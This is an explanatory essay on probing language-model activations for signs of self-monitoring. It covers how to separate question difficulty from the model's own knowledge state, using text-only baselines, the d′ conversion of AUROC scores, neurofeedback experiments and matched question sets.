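# Separating input difficulty from internal state when probing language models for self-monitoring

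## What a probe reads, and why difficulty is a rival explanation

A large language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. At each of its layers, it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the *activation* (or hidden state). The activation depends on the text and on the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards.

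A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that predicts some property from a model's activation, while the model stays unchanged. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) defines the general form as a function g that maps f_l(x), the activation at layer l for an input x, to an estimate of the property. Much early work probed for grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. More recent probes predict whether the model will answer a question correctly, sometimes before it has written any of the answer, and often do so well above chance.

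A probe may predict a model's mistakes because the model represents what it knows, or because the probe picks up only how hard each question is. In the first case, the model could decline a question, or look the answer up, instead of making one up. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, calls difficulty the obvious rival explanation and gives the example of a teacher who forecasts a mistake on every hard problem. Many of those forecasts will come true even if the teacher never looks at the student's work.

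### A probe that predicts success before the answer

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, ran a very simple version of the experiment. They asked six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters questions and saved the activation at the last token of each question, before the model began to answer. Then they let the model answer, choosing the most likely next token at each step, and marked the answer against a reference. That mark, right or wrong, is the *correctness label* the probe has to predict.

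The probe itself needs only two averages. One is the mean activation over the questions the model got right, μ_true, and the other is the mean over those it got wrong, μ_false. The difference w = μ_true − μ_false gives a direction in activation space. For a new question with activation h, and with μ as the midpoint between the two averages, the score is

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

which is how far the activation lies towards the "right" side. The team chose this over a stronger classifier on purpose, to find out whether one straight direction separates future successes from future failures. It took little data. A direction from 2,560 trivia questions did as well as one from the full 48,540.

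They measured the result by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model got right has a higher score than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC needs no cut-off, and a predictor that always forecasts success gets 0.5 however often the model succeeds.

On held-out questions from TriviaQA, a large set of general trivia, the direction scored between 0.734 and 0.826, depending on the model. Without retraining, it scored 0.732 to 0.880 on which country a city belongs to and 0.680 to 0.825 on the birth years of notable people. It scored lower on which country won a given Olympic event (0.586 to 0.770). Asking the models for a confidence between 0 and 100 usually worked less well, and for Llama 3.1 8B it was no better than guessing on trivia.

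Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a predictor that was given only a numerical summary of the question text, produced by a separate OpenAI model. On TriviaQA, the stronger version of this text predictor beat the direction for all six models, with AUROCs of 0.834 to 0.898. On birth years, its AUROCs fell to between 0.516 and 0.619, far below the direction's. The team take this drop to mean that the text predictor had learned quirks of TriviaQA, while the direction reflects the model's own competence. The explanation for the text predictor is plausible, but the drop doesn't show that the direction reflects competence, because a direction that tracked how well known a question's subject is would also transfer from trivia to birth years.

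The direction trained on trivia scored 0.782 to 0.858 on one-line sums such as 5 plus 2, but only 0.499 to 0.601 on GSM8K, a set of multi-step grade-school word problems. Training on more trivia questions did not help, and no model scored above 0.678 on GSM8K even with the best layer for that dataset. A direction trained on GSM8K itself separated right from wrong answers with an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.67, against about 0.50 for the trivia direction. The activations therefore carry some information about success on word problems, but along a different direction. The team suggests that recalling facts and reasoning with numbers may rely on separate internal checks. Another possible reason is that the model has not yet written out any of the calculation at the last token of a word problem, so the activation may reflect little beyond what kind of problem it is.

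### Difficulty, knowledge and monitoring

A probe that predicts correctness could be tracking any of the following:

- *Item difficulty* is how likely a population of answerers is to miss the question. It is a property of the question, and would be the same if the model under study had never existed.
- The *knowledge state* is whether, and how strongly, this particular model can retrieve the answer to this question.
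- A *monitoring representation* is an activation pattern that represents the model's own knowledge state, as distinct from the question and from the knowledge state itself.

A library makes a fair comparison. Difficulty is how few libraries own the book, the knowledge state is whether this library has it on the shelf, and a monitoring representation is the entry in the catalogue. A visitor who knows nothing about this library can still guess from the book's rarity and will usually be right. The catalogue can also be wrong, in either direction, which is one reason to keep it apart from the shelf. (Reading the shelf through a window doesn't prove that there is a catalogue, and Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that access to an internal state falls short of monitoring it.)

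Models usually know the answers to easy questions and miss hard ones, so the most informative cases are hard questions that the model happens to know and easy ones that it happens to miss. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues give some examples for Mistral 7B. Asked for the birth year of Jim Carter, a British actor, the model correctly answered 1948. Asked about A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, it answered 1892, which is ten years too late. Nobody measured the difficulty of these two questions, but more has surely been written about Milne. The probe's score for Carter was among the lowest for any right answer, and its score for Milne was among the highest for any wrong answer. In both cases the score matched how famous the person was rather than whether the model knew the answer.

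This evidence is only suggestive. The team picked these questions because they were the most extreme errors, and any imperfect probe will make some extreme errors. The Milne case may also show the model monitoring itself badly, by wrongly representing itself as knowing the date. The team favours a similar interpretation and calls the direction a confidence axis, citing the low scores of "I don't know" answers. But models presumably give that answer most often about obscure things, so a difficulty direction would also give those answers low scores.

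Probes can read difficulty from a model's activations. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains probes on the same pre-answer activations to predict either human difficulty, estimated with item response theory from many examinees' results, or the model's own success rate. The probes reached rank correlations (where 1 means the same ordering) of 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. Part of the gap may come from noise in the success rate, which is estimated from repeated attempts. Still, a probe trained on correctness labels learns whatever predicts them, so it can rely on difficulty, which is easy to read, rather than on the model's knowledge state.

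Kirin tried to measure how much of one probe's success came from question difficulty. The probe read a model's activations over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning about logic puzzles, before any answer appeared. It predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens. On a second set of 1,164 questions, token confidence plus simple facts about the question predicted correctness as well as the activations did. Adding the activations improved the prediction by about 0.05, which was not statistically significant. Because comparing different questions could not settle whether the probe was reading difficulty, Kirin also compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, which keeps difficulty equal. The probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time. This is evidence that the probe reads something besides difficulty, but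 it comes from only 73 pairs, and a language model fine-tuned on the same 48 tokens did about as well from the words alone.

### Why nobody can remove "everything about the input"

It makes no sense, taken literally, to demand that a study remove the question entirely and then test what the probe can still do. Explaining why requires a little notation.

Write x for the text, θ for the parameters and h for the activation. Ordinarily a model adds no random noise while it computes an activation, so h is a function of the text:

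h = f_θ(x)

With θ fixed, the knowledge state K is a function of the text as well, K = k_θ(x), because the same model facing the same question either can or can't retrieve the answer. Anyone who knew x and had unlimited computing power could therefore work out K. In the language of information theory, the uncertainty left in K once x is known is zero, H(K | x) = 0, and a quantity with no uncertainty left can share no further information with anything. It follows that

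I(h; K | x) = 0

where I(h; K | x) is the information that h gives about K beyond what x already gives. This holds for every deterministic model, including one that monitors itself perfectly. A study that "controls for the input" in this sense will find nothing, and the finding will mean nothing. Letting the model sample its answers at random doesn't help, since the activation at the end of the question is the same before every sample and cannot forecast the luck of the draw.

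Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made this argument about grammar in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They showed that the activations of BERT, an early language model, contain exactly as much information about a sentence's syntax as the sentence itself. Their proof uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem that computation can lose information but never add any. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) had already noted that, for the same reason, a network's deeper layers cannot contain more information than its earlier ones, even though simple classifiers do better on the deeper layers.

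Pimentel and colleagues had to assume that no two sentences produce the same activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this for standard language models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. With probability one over the random starting parameters, different prompts give different activations at the last token, and training preserves this. In billions of comparisons on six real models, they found no two prompts with the same activation. In principle, one can therefore recover the whole question from the activation that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues probed, and that activation has no separate part for facts about the model.

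The same point applies to a condition that Singh and colleagues set for claims of introspection. They require a label that depends on the model's internal state to have low mutual information with the input and high mutual information with the hidden states. No deterministic model can meet this condition, because the input always carries at least as much information about the label as the hidden states do. The condition makes sense if it refers instead to the information that a predictor of limited power can extract. Their experiments test this version by training classifiers on input embeddings.

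### What depends on the text and what depends on the parameters

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, supply the repair. Their example is an encrypted document, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain version and is useless to a reader without the key. What matters is *usable* information, the amount that some stated family V of predictors, such as all linear ones, can get out. They define the remaining uncertainty H_V as the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach. For a correctness label C and a baseline B that summarizes the question, the usable information that activations add is

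I_V(h → C | B) = H_V(C | B) − H_V(C | B, h)

and, unlike the Shannon version, this can be above zero. To estimate it, one trains a predictor on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the activations, and subtracts the performance of the baseline alone.

That differs from training a probe on the activations alone and comparing its score with the baseline's. Such a probe can score lower than the baseline even when the activations contain information that the text summary lacks, because they may lack other information that the summary has. The trivia result above comes from this kind of comparison. The text predictor beat the direction, but the result doesn't show whether the two together would have beaten the text alone.

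Even a clear gain from the combination could still be explained by difficulty. Language models extract a lot of information from text, so their activations may contain a better estimate of difficulty than the baseline does. The important distinction is between what any observer could compute from x and what depends on θ. Suppose the parameters change so that the model learns one fact, while the question stays the same word for word. The model's knowledge state has changed but the item's difficulty has not, so a probe that reads only difficulty should give the same score as before.

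A model's strength or weakness in a topic is hard to classify as information about the question or about the model. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) splits the information in a hidden state into a question side, which different models could share, and a model side, which is specific to one model. Seo and colleagues observe that a model may be strong in science and weak in history, so the topic of a question predicts success. They count this as a question-side shortcut. The weakness in history depends on θ, but anyone who has seen the model's past results can learn it without access to the activations, and it doesn't show whether the model knows a particular date. Their classification therefore seems right for the present purpose, and "any observer" should mean one who has the text and the model's record on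 other questions.

A causal graph shows how these quantities connect. The text refers to a fact, and the fact has a frequency, meaning how often people have written about it. Frequency has an arrow to item difficulty, because people tend to know facts that are often written about, and an arrow to the parameters, because frequent facts appear more often in training data. The text and the parameters each have arrows to both the knowledge state and the activation. If the activation reflects what the model can retrieve, whether directly or through a monitoring representation, the knowledge state also has an arrow to the activation. The knowledge state has another arrow to correctness.

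Item difficulty and this model's correctness are correlated because they share causes, not because difficulty affects correctness. The shared causes are frequency and, for some questions, the number of steps or confusing wording. A probe can therefore predict correctness from the knowledge state, or it can read the text's frequency and difficulty from the activation without using the knowledge state. An AUROC of 0.8 doesn't show which of these the probe is doing.

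Correctness labels can partly record something other than what the model knows, and a probe may learn to predict that part. Seo and colleagues found question sets that list physics as Daniel Bernoulli's only field, so other true answers count as errors. Kirin found that on GSM8K, 60.6% of answers were correct with a limit of 224 new tokens, while with 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that a program could parse were correct.

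### The same dispute about animals

Psychologists have argued over this ambiguity since the 1990s. In a 1995 experiment by J. D. Smith and colleagues, a dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for anything lower, and could press a third to skip to an easy trial. It skipped mostly when the tone was close to 2,100 Hz, where it also made the most mistakes. Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, objects that this design ties difficulty to pitch, so the dolphin may just have learned which tones were less often rewarded. He calls this a public mechanism, as opposed to a private one that draws on the animal's own memory or uncertainty, and remarks that where the cues are public, a friend could judge your chances about as well as you could. *The comparative study of metacognition* (2008) uses formal models to show that simple aversion to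 error-prone stimuli remains a possible explanation, and that comparing the trials an animal chose with those it had to take does not rule it out. Hampton's 2001 experiment came closer to ruling it out by changing what the animal knew. Rhesus monkeys had to accept or decline a memory test before they saw it, and on some trials the experimenter had shown them nothing to remember. They overwhelmingly declined those tests, and they declined more often after long delays than after short ones. Hampton tentatively concluded that introspection was the most likely remaining explanation. The dispute continues, with Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, explaining such "uncertainty monitoring" as first-order estimates of risk, while Hampton (2019) holds that some of it appears to rest on introspection of private mental states.

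Researchers who probe language models can closely replicate the monkey experiment by changing the information available to the model. They can also use several easier controls.

| Family of controls | What it varies | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Input-only baseline | What the predictor sees: the question alone, or the model's activations as well | The questions, the model and the correctness labels |
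| Matched questions | Whether this model knows the answer, from one question to another | The model, and the features on which the questions match, such as topic, frequency and difficulty |
| Statistical control | The questions, as they come | The model, and (by calculation) the measured frequency and difficulty |
| Comparison across models | The parameters, and so the activations that the probe reads | The questions, and the model whose correctness the probe predicts |
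| Changing what the model knows | The knowledge state | The text of the question, and so its difficulty |

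## Measuring how much the question text alone predicts

The easiest control to run is an *input-only baseline*, a predictor of the model's correctness that is given the question but none of the model's activations beyond its input embeddings. It reuses the probe's questions, correctness labels and train-test split, but its classifier takes a summary of the text as input instead of activations. If it does about as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the model represents its own knowledge.

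The comparison is only as good as the summary, because a poor summary makes any probe look impressive.

### Four baselines, from weak to strong

The weakest baseline uses the question's length, perhaps with a few other simple counts. It can't tell apart two questions of the same length, but it is worth running because probes sometimes depend on these features. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026), in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, trained probes to tell prompts in knowledge-oriented exam subjects, such as law, from prompts in reasoning-oriented ones, such as mathematics. Their target was not correctness, but the same method applies. On the MMLU-Pro exam questions, their probes gave significant results at 70 or more places inside four of the five models. After they removed from the activations everything that six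 simple prompt features, such as token count, could predict, no significant results remained. But on the related MMLU questions, the same adjustment left significant results in four of the five models.

Word counts carry more information. The usual version, TF-IDF, gives more weight to words that occur often in the question and are rare across the dataset. A classifier can then learn, for example, that the model tends to answer questions containing "born" incorrectly. The classifier ignores word order. It also can't use names that weren't in its training data, which is a serious limitation for trivia, where many names appear only once.

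A small sentence encoder is a network that maps sentences with similar meanings to similar vectors. It can give similar vectors to two questions about rivers even if they share no words. But it contains little information about the world, so it may not separate a famous river from an obscure one, and fame is a large part of what makes a trivia question easy.

The last baseline uses the model's own layer-0 embeddings, the vectors it looks up for each token before its first layer runs. These vectors are learned in training, so they may reflect how common each token was in the training data. They can't contain a retrieved answer, since a token has the same vector in every question. Researchers often average them over the question, which discards word order, so "Did Brazil beat Germany?" and "Did Germany beat Brazil?" get the same average. An unusual name may also be split into several common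 tokens whose average doesn't identify the person. The ordering of the baselines from weak to strong is therefore rough, and a sentence encoder will sometimes beat layer 0. It makes sense to run all four and compare the probe with the best of them, or with a predictor that combines them.

Stronger text baselines exist. The text predictor that outperformed the activations of all six models on TriviaQA used vectors from a commercial OpenAI encoder. Another large language model can also serve as the baseline, although its predictions would also depend on its own knowledge.

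The probe and the text baseline also need equal treatment. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad reduced both the activations and their text features (weighted counts of short letter sequences) to 64 numbers and trained the same kind of classifier on each. On MMLU, the text alone reached a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the two classes) of 0.755. The activations reached 0.773 to 0.825 across five models, but the advantage was not significant for any of them. The activations may still have added information that the procedure failed to detect. When the pair planted an artificial signal alongside one model's activations, the full procedure missed it in all ten trials, even at the greatest strength they tried.

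How the questions are divided between training and testing also matters. As a check, the same pair split 16 exam subjects alphabetically, a distinction that should be meaningless. A probe trained on examples from every subject still scored 0.802, presumably because it could identify the subjects. When they kept whole subjects out of training, the score fell to 0.574, which was not significant. A correctness probe can also score well by identifying the subject if the model does well in some subjects and badly in others.

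### The Approximate Question-side Effect

Seo and colleagues turned this comparison into a measure of self-awareness. They call the text's share of the prediction the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE, and calculate it as follows:

1. Ask the model each question and mark the answer right or wrong.
2. Save the model's hidden state at the position where the answer begins, and train a small three-layer network to predict the mark from it.
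3. Put the same questions through sBERT, a sentence encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, and train a fresh copy of the network to predict the same marks from sBERT's vectors. The score of this second network is the AQE.
4. Subtract the AQE from the probe's score. The remainder is the estimate of what the probe gets from "model-side" information.

The reasoning behind step 3 is that sBERT contains no information about the model under study and is too small to know many answers itself, so any success must come from properties of the question. For LLaMA-3-8B, the AQE lay between 66.67 and 82.61 on six datasets, where 50 is guessing (Seo and colleagues multiply AUROC by 100). Earlier studies had reported scores above 80 on some of these datasets as evidence that models can predict their own errors, but sBERT achieved a good part of that performance from the question text alone.

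Seo and colleagues trace the effect mainly to three shortcuts. The first is incomplete answer keys. In ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field of work, and a predictor can learn to expect an error whenever a ParaRel question asks about someone's field. The second is domain. LLaMA-3-8B's success rate on ParaRel is close to 0 or 1 in many domains, so a predictor can do well largely by recognising the domain. The third is question type, since a guess is often right on a yes-or-no question but rarely on an open one. On the trivia set Mintaka, the model got 73% of yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of those with a numerical answer.

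They expect difficulty to be a minor problem within any one dataset, because its questions tend to be about equally complex. This seems wrong for factual questions, since two questions can be identical except for a name, and one name can be a thousand times more obscure than the other.

Their criticism of SelfAware, a dataset that other researchers built to test whether models know what they don't know, is more convincing. SelfAware mixes answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?", and scores a model on telling them apart. Each question has the same label for a model with 1 billion parameters, a model with 70 billion and a human, whatever they know. The task therefore tests reading comprehension, and a perfect score would be no evidence of self-knowledge. In any dataset, labels that would stay the same if one model were swapped for another do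 not describe a model's state of knowledge.

On ParaRel, the probe on LLaMA-3-8B's hidden states scored 88.76 and the question-only network scored 82.61, a gap of 6.15. Seo and colleagues then split the data so that no domain appeared in both the training and test sets. The probe fell to 70.34 and the question-only network to 57.55, widening the gap to 12.79. They conclude that probes make more use of model-side information once the shortcuts are gone.

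### Why the two scores do not subtract

The drop in the probe's score is real and important, but the conclusion about the gap is unreliable because it assumes AUROC is additive, with the probe's score equal to a question-side score plus a model-side score. An uninformative signal scores 50, so two uninformative signals would add up to a perfect 100.

One could rescue the formula by adding only the parts above 50. The gap of 6.15 would then mean that model-side information scores about 56 on its own. But Seo and colleagues also tested the model's confidence in the first token of its answer, which they regard as mostly model-side, and it scored 71.03 on the same questions. (This isn't decisive. They argue that a single number has little room for information about the question, but difficulty is itself a single number.)

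A better method is to convert each AUROC to d′, a measure from signal detection theory. It is the distance between the average score of the right answers and that of the wrong answers, in standard deviations. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same variance, then

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 comes from comparing two scores, one for a random right answer and one for a random wrong answer: each has a variance of 1, so their difference has a variance of 2.

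Suppose that the probe combines a question-side signal Q and a model-side signal M, and that the two are independent among the right answers and among the wrong ones. The best weighted sum of the two then satisfies

d′² = d′_Q² + d′_M²

so it is the squares that subtract. On ParaRel before the split, AUROCs of 0.8876 and 0.8261 correspond to d′ values of 1.717 and 1.328. The model-side part is

d′_M = √(1.717² − 1.328²) ≈ 1.09, which is an AUROC of about 0.78.

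After the split, 0.7034 and 0.5755 correspond to 0.755 and 0.269, which gives

d′_M = √(0.755² − 0.269²) ≈ 0.71, which is an AUROC of about 0.69.

Measured this way, the order reverses, and the model-side part was larger before the split than after it. The gap grew because the same signal adds more points to a low baseline than to a high one. If the model-side signal had kept its earlier strength, it would have lifted the probe about 21 points above the question-only network after the split, but the actual lift was less than 13.

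The same thing happens on the two other short-answer datasets that Seo and colleagues cleaned up. For HotpotQA, they removed questions that compare two given options. For Mintaka, they removed yes-or-no and numerical questions and tested on new domains.

| Questions (LLaMA-3-8B, AUROC × 100) | Probe | Question only | Difference | Model-side part by d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 88.76 | 82.61 | 6.15 | 78 |
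| ParaRel, new domains | 70.34 | 57.55 | 12.79 | 69 |
| HotpotQA | 80.58 | 70.14 | 10.44 | 75 |
| HotpotQA, cleaned | 73.17 | 55.37 | 17.80 | 73 |
| Mintaka | 77.09 | 66.67 | 10.42 | 73 |
| Mintaka, cleaned, new domains | 72.79 | 61.62 | 11.17 | 70 |

(The differences are simple subtractions of the printed scores, and a few of the paper's own differences don't match them. The paper also has two question-only scores for HotpotQA. The other one, 68.37, is identical to its figure for a different dataset, and using it would not change the order.)

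The 0.78 figure is still not a measurement of self-monitoring. The conversion assumes that scores are normal with equal variance, that the probe weighs the two signals perfectly, and that the signals are independent. Independence is the least plausible assumption, because models tend to know more about things that are easy for everyone. If the two signals had a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the ParaRel figures would be about 0.85 and 0.70. With a correlation of −0.3, they would be 0.67 and 0.66. The order is the same in both cases, but the size of the difference depends on the correlation.

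The probe had never trained on the new domains, so the fall from 0.78 to 0.69 may reflect how poorly it extracted information from the hidden states there. The hidden states do not necessarily contain less model-side information about those domains.

The calculation also treats sBERT's score as the full predictive value of the text, and that score is probably too low. An encoder without information about who is famous can't capture how hard a question about a person is, and any difficulty that sBERT misses but LLaMA's hidden states carry is counted in the remainder as "self-awareness". Seo and colleagues present sBERT's lack of knowledge as an advantage, since an encoder that contained the answers would confound the comparison. However, if a modestly better encoder had scored 0.87 on ParaRel, the model-side part would have dropped from 0.78 to 0.67.

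The conditional comparison of Hewitt and colleagues is better than subtracting AUROCs because it doesn't require an assumption about how AUROCs combine, though it still requires a strong encoder.

### When the labels come from the model's own activations

Some experiments seem to avoid these problems because they take their labels from the model's activations. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted neurofeedback, in which people watch a live reading of their own brain activity and learn to change it. They picked a direction in the model's activation space, ran sentences through the model, and labelled each sentence 1 or 0 according to where its activations fell along that direction. They then showed the model a series of sentences with these labels and asked it to label a new one.

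One direction came from a logistic regression that separated moral from immoral behaviour in the ETHICS dataset. The others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Llama 3.1 8B improved as it saw more examples. It did best on the morality direction, and better on early principal components than on later ones. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor some of their internal activations.

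But where a sentence falls on a morality direction depends mostly on whether it describes something immoral, which is apparent from the text. Singh and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways, using the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. For the principal components, they trained a linear classifier only on the average layer-0 embedding of each sentence, with 100 to 400 training examples. The classifier usually predicted as well as or better than the model itself did after the same number of examples. For the morality direction, they randomly shuffled the moral and immoral labels before fitting the regression, which still produces a definite direction in activation space, but a meaningless one. The models' accuracy on it fell close to the majority-class baseline, the score for always giving the more common label.

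The layer-0 result shows that a predictor can do the task without seeing any hidden layer, so success at it is no evidence that the model has access to its hidden layers. The shuffled labels are harder to interpret. Singh and colleagues intend them to make the input uninformative, but the label is still a function of the sentence, and shuffling only makes that function hard to guess. The task may also be too hard for a model that does monitor itself. A few hundred examples are not many for learning an arbitrary direction among thousands of dimensions, even for a learner that can read every activation. A model could also monitor itself without being able to report an arbitrary direction, just as people can report hunger but aren't expected to report the activity of a random mixture of their neurons. Training a probe on the hidden activations with the same examples would show whether the task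 is learnable.

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) adapted the design to beliefs. A typical prompt states that George Auriol worked in London, though he actually worked in Paris, and then asks where he worked. The researchers measured how widely each of the two answers could be decoded from the hidden states across layers and steps of the response. They sorted these "belief dominance" values into three groups, and the model had to predict the group after seeing 30 examples.

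Singh and colleagues gave a linear classifier the layer-0 embeddings of just two items, such as "George Auriol" and "London", with no sign that the prompt contained a conflict. On a balanced test where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33, Llama 3 70B had predicted the groups with an accuracy of 0.47 for the true answer and 0.39 for the false one. The layer-0 classifiers reached 0.49 to 0.50 for the true answer and 0.51 to 0.54 for the false one. Gemma 3 27B showed the same pattern. The comparison was not quite even, because the classifiers had 450 training examples and the models had 30. Still, the names alone clearly carry much of the information, and Singh and colleagues suspect that name frequency is the reason.

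Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also argued that if the model were only matching surface patterns, changing its internal state should not change its predictions. When they injected a vector for the false answer, the predicted dominance of that answer rose and that of the true one fell. Singh and colleagues reply that the model may compute its prediction directly from its representations of the two names, in which case altering those representations would alter the prediction without any monitoring. Their reply seems right, because the injection shows only that the representation affects the prediction, which is also true of every ordinary classification the model makes.

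Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues designed *In-Context Neurofeedback* (September 2026) to rule out the text-only explanation. They studied control of activations rather than reports about them. They told a model to maximise a score while repeating the same fixed sentence on each of 50 turns. The score came from a probe on the model's activations, such as one for positive sentiment, but the model saw only the number. A higher probe output raised the score in some sessions and lowered it in others, and in a third set the scores were random. Since the sentence never changed, the model couldn't succeed by writing something more cheerful.

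The 120 tests covered four models, three datasets, five layers and two outcome measures. In 45 of them, the final turn differed significantly in the direction expected if the models had control. The effects were all small (below 0.5 on the standard scales) and concentrated in one model, Qwen3-8B, and in the sentiment data. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models showed no reliable control.

Even the 45 positive results may not show control, because fixing the sentence doesn't fix the whole input. The conversation also contains the scores, which can affect the activations on the repeated sentence. Sentiment readings drifted upwards in all the sessions. Once a reading is high, the model sees good scores in sessions that reward positivity and bad scores in sessions that reward negativity. A run of good scores might well make the context more positive even if the model controls nothing.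 This would fit the cluster of significant results in the sentiment data, though nobody has shown that it explains them. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) compared instructions to raise and to lower the same score. With the sentence fixed, it found small effects in three of ten models. In free writing, an outside model moved the scores about as far as the model itself did.

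### Control tasks check the probe

Researchers often report a *control task* alongside a probe to check whether the probe is flexible enough to learn almost anything from the activations. It is easy to mistake a control task for an input-only baseline, which serves a different purpose.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests probes that predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. Its control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same at every occurrence, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity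 of 4.5 points, so its high accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone, since such a probe should be able to learn the task from any representations.

High selectivity does not rule out difficulty, because a simple probe that read only difficulty would fail on random labels and therefore score as highly selective. The original method also doesn't work for correctness, because it relies on the same words appearing in training and test, and questions normally don't repeat. If every question gets its own random label, no probe can beat an AUROC of 0.5 on new questions.

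The control becomes useful again if it shuffles labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching, which copies a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into another run of the model, will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One of the controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks any other link between states and labels. On average, the real probes beat this control by 0.284 in AUROC on LLaMA 3.1 8B and by 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

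Someone studying correctness could likewise shuffle the right and wrong labels among the questions within each domain and train a control probe on them. The control probe's score on new questions would then come from the domains' success rates. The real probe would have to beat that score, but it could still do so by detecting which questions within each domain are harder.

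## Building question sets matched on everything except whether the model knows the answer

Matching is meant to remove the question text's predictive power before probing, whereas an input-only baseline measures it. The researcher pairs questions the model can answer with similar questions it can't, so that the text alone doesn't predict which ones it can answer. If a probe still distinguishes the two groups, difficulty becomes a less likely explanation, and the more similar the questions are, the less likely it is.

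### The procedure

The first step is to choose relations (types of fact, such as a book's author) that have one checkable answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, sorted 24 relations by whether the answer is hard to guess and whether it is well defined. Capitals are too easy to guess because there are only about 200 of them. Birthplaces are poorly defined because the answer could be a city, a region or a country. The team kept spouse, author, manufacturer and record label. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, also dropped record labels because many songs share a title. They asked only about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth.

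The next step is to ask the model each question several times, label the question known if nearly all the answers are right and unknown if nearly all are wrong, and discard the rest. A model with a 30% chance of guessing the right answer will get five out of five only 0.24% of the time. But discarding the middle removes the questions whose outcome is hardest to predict, so the probe's AUROC on the remaining ones overstates how well it would do on ordinary questions.

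Each known question then needs an unknown partner with the same relation, the same type of answer, about the same length and an equally popular entity. The usual proxy for popularity is Wikipedia page views, which are best compared on a logarithmic scale. The names should also split into a similar number of tokens, which has to be checked for each model. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) found that the number of tokens in a name separated famous Polish athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.681 under one tokenizer and 0.612 under another. If a relation has few possible answers, matching on the answer also helps, since a model that outputs "United States" by default will be right about every American. Questions without a close partner have to be dropped.

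Both members of a pair should be on the same side of the train/test split, along with every other question about their entities. Otherwise the probe may simply memorise names. Separating a pair also means that the test question closely resembles a training question with the opposite label, which can push a text classifier's score below 0.5 and hide a real leak.

The final step is to train the text baselines on the matched set, with page views as an added predictor, and confirm that the AUROC falls to about 0.5. How close it should be depends on the number of questions. With n test questions in each class, the standard error of an uninformative predictor's AUROC is roughly 1/√(6n). This is 0.018 for 500 questions per class but 0.063 for 42, so a baseline AUROC of 0.60 could easily be chance in the smaller set. If a baseline beats chance, the remedy is to find out which feature it uses, match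 on that feature, and test again on fresh questions. The questions need to be fresh because dropping questions until the baseline fails on one particular test set is little evidence that the classes are matched.

### Three kinds of match

The procedure above compares different entities of equal popularity. For example, Mistral 7B correctly answered a question about the birth year of the actor Jim Carter. A good match would be a question the model reliably gets wrong about the birth year of another British actor with a similar name length and about as many page views. A probe that detects only fame should score the two questions about the same.

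However, a person's fame is different from how often a particular fact about them appears in text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of models from how many facts they know, measured prominence by the number of Wikipedia language editions that link to an entity. This number had a correlation of only 0.50 with whether models recognised the entity. Prominence also helped much less with dates than with names, which fits the idea that each fact must itself appear often enough for a model to learn it. For example, one actor's birth year may appear in hundreds of articles while that of an equally famous actor does not.

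Comparing different facts about the same entity holds familiarity with the name fixed. Suppose a model knows who directed *Inception* but not when the film came out. The two questions ask about different relations, so a text classifier could learn that directors are easier than dates. Adding a second film whose date the model knows but whose director it doesn't removes this cue. Each film and each relation then appears in one question the model can answer and one it can't, so neither alone predicts whether the model knows the answer. The frequency of each particular fact remains uncontrolled.

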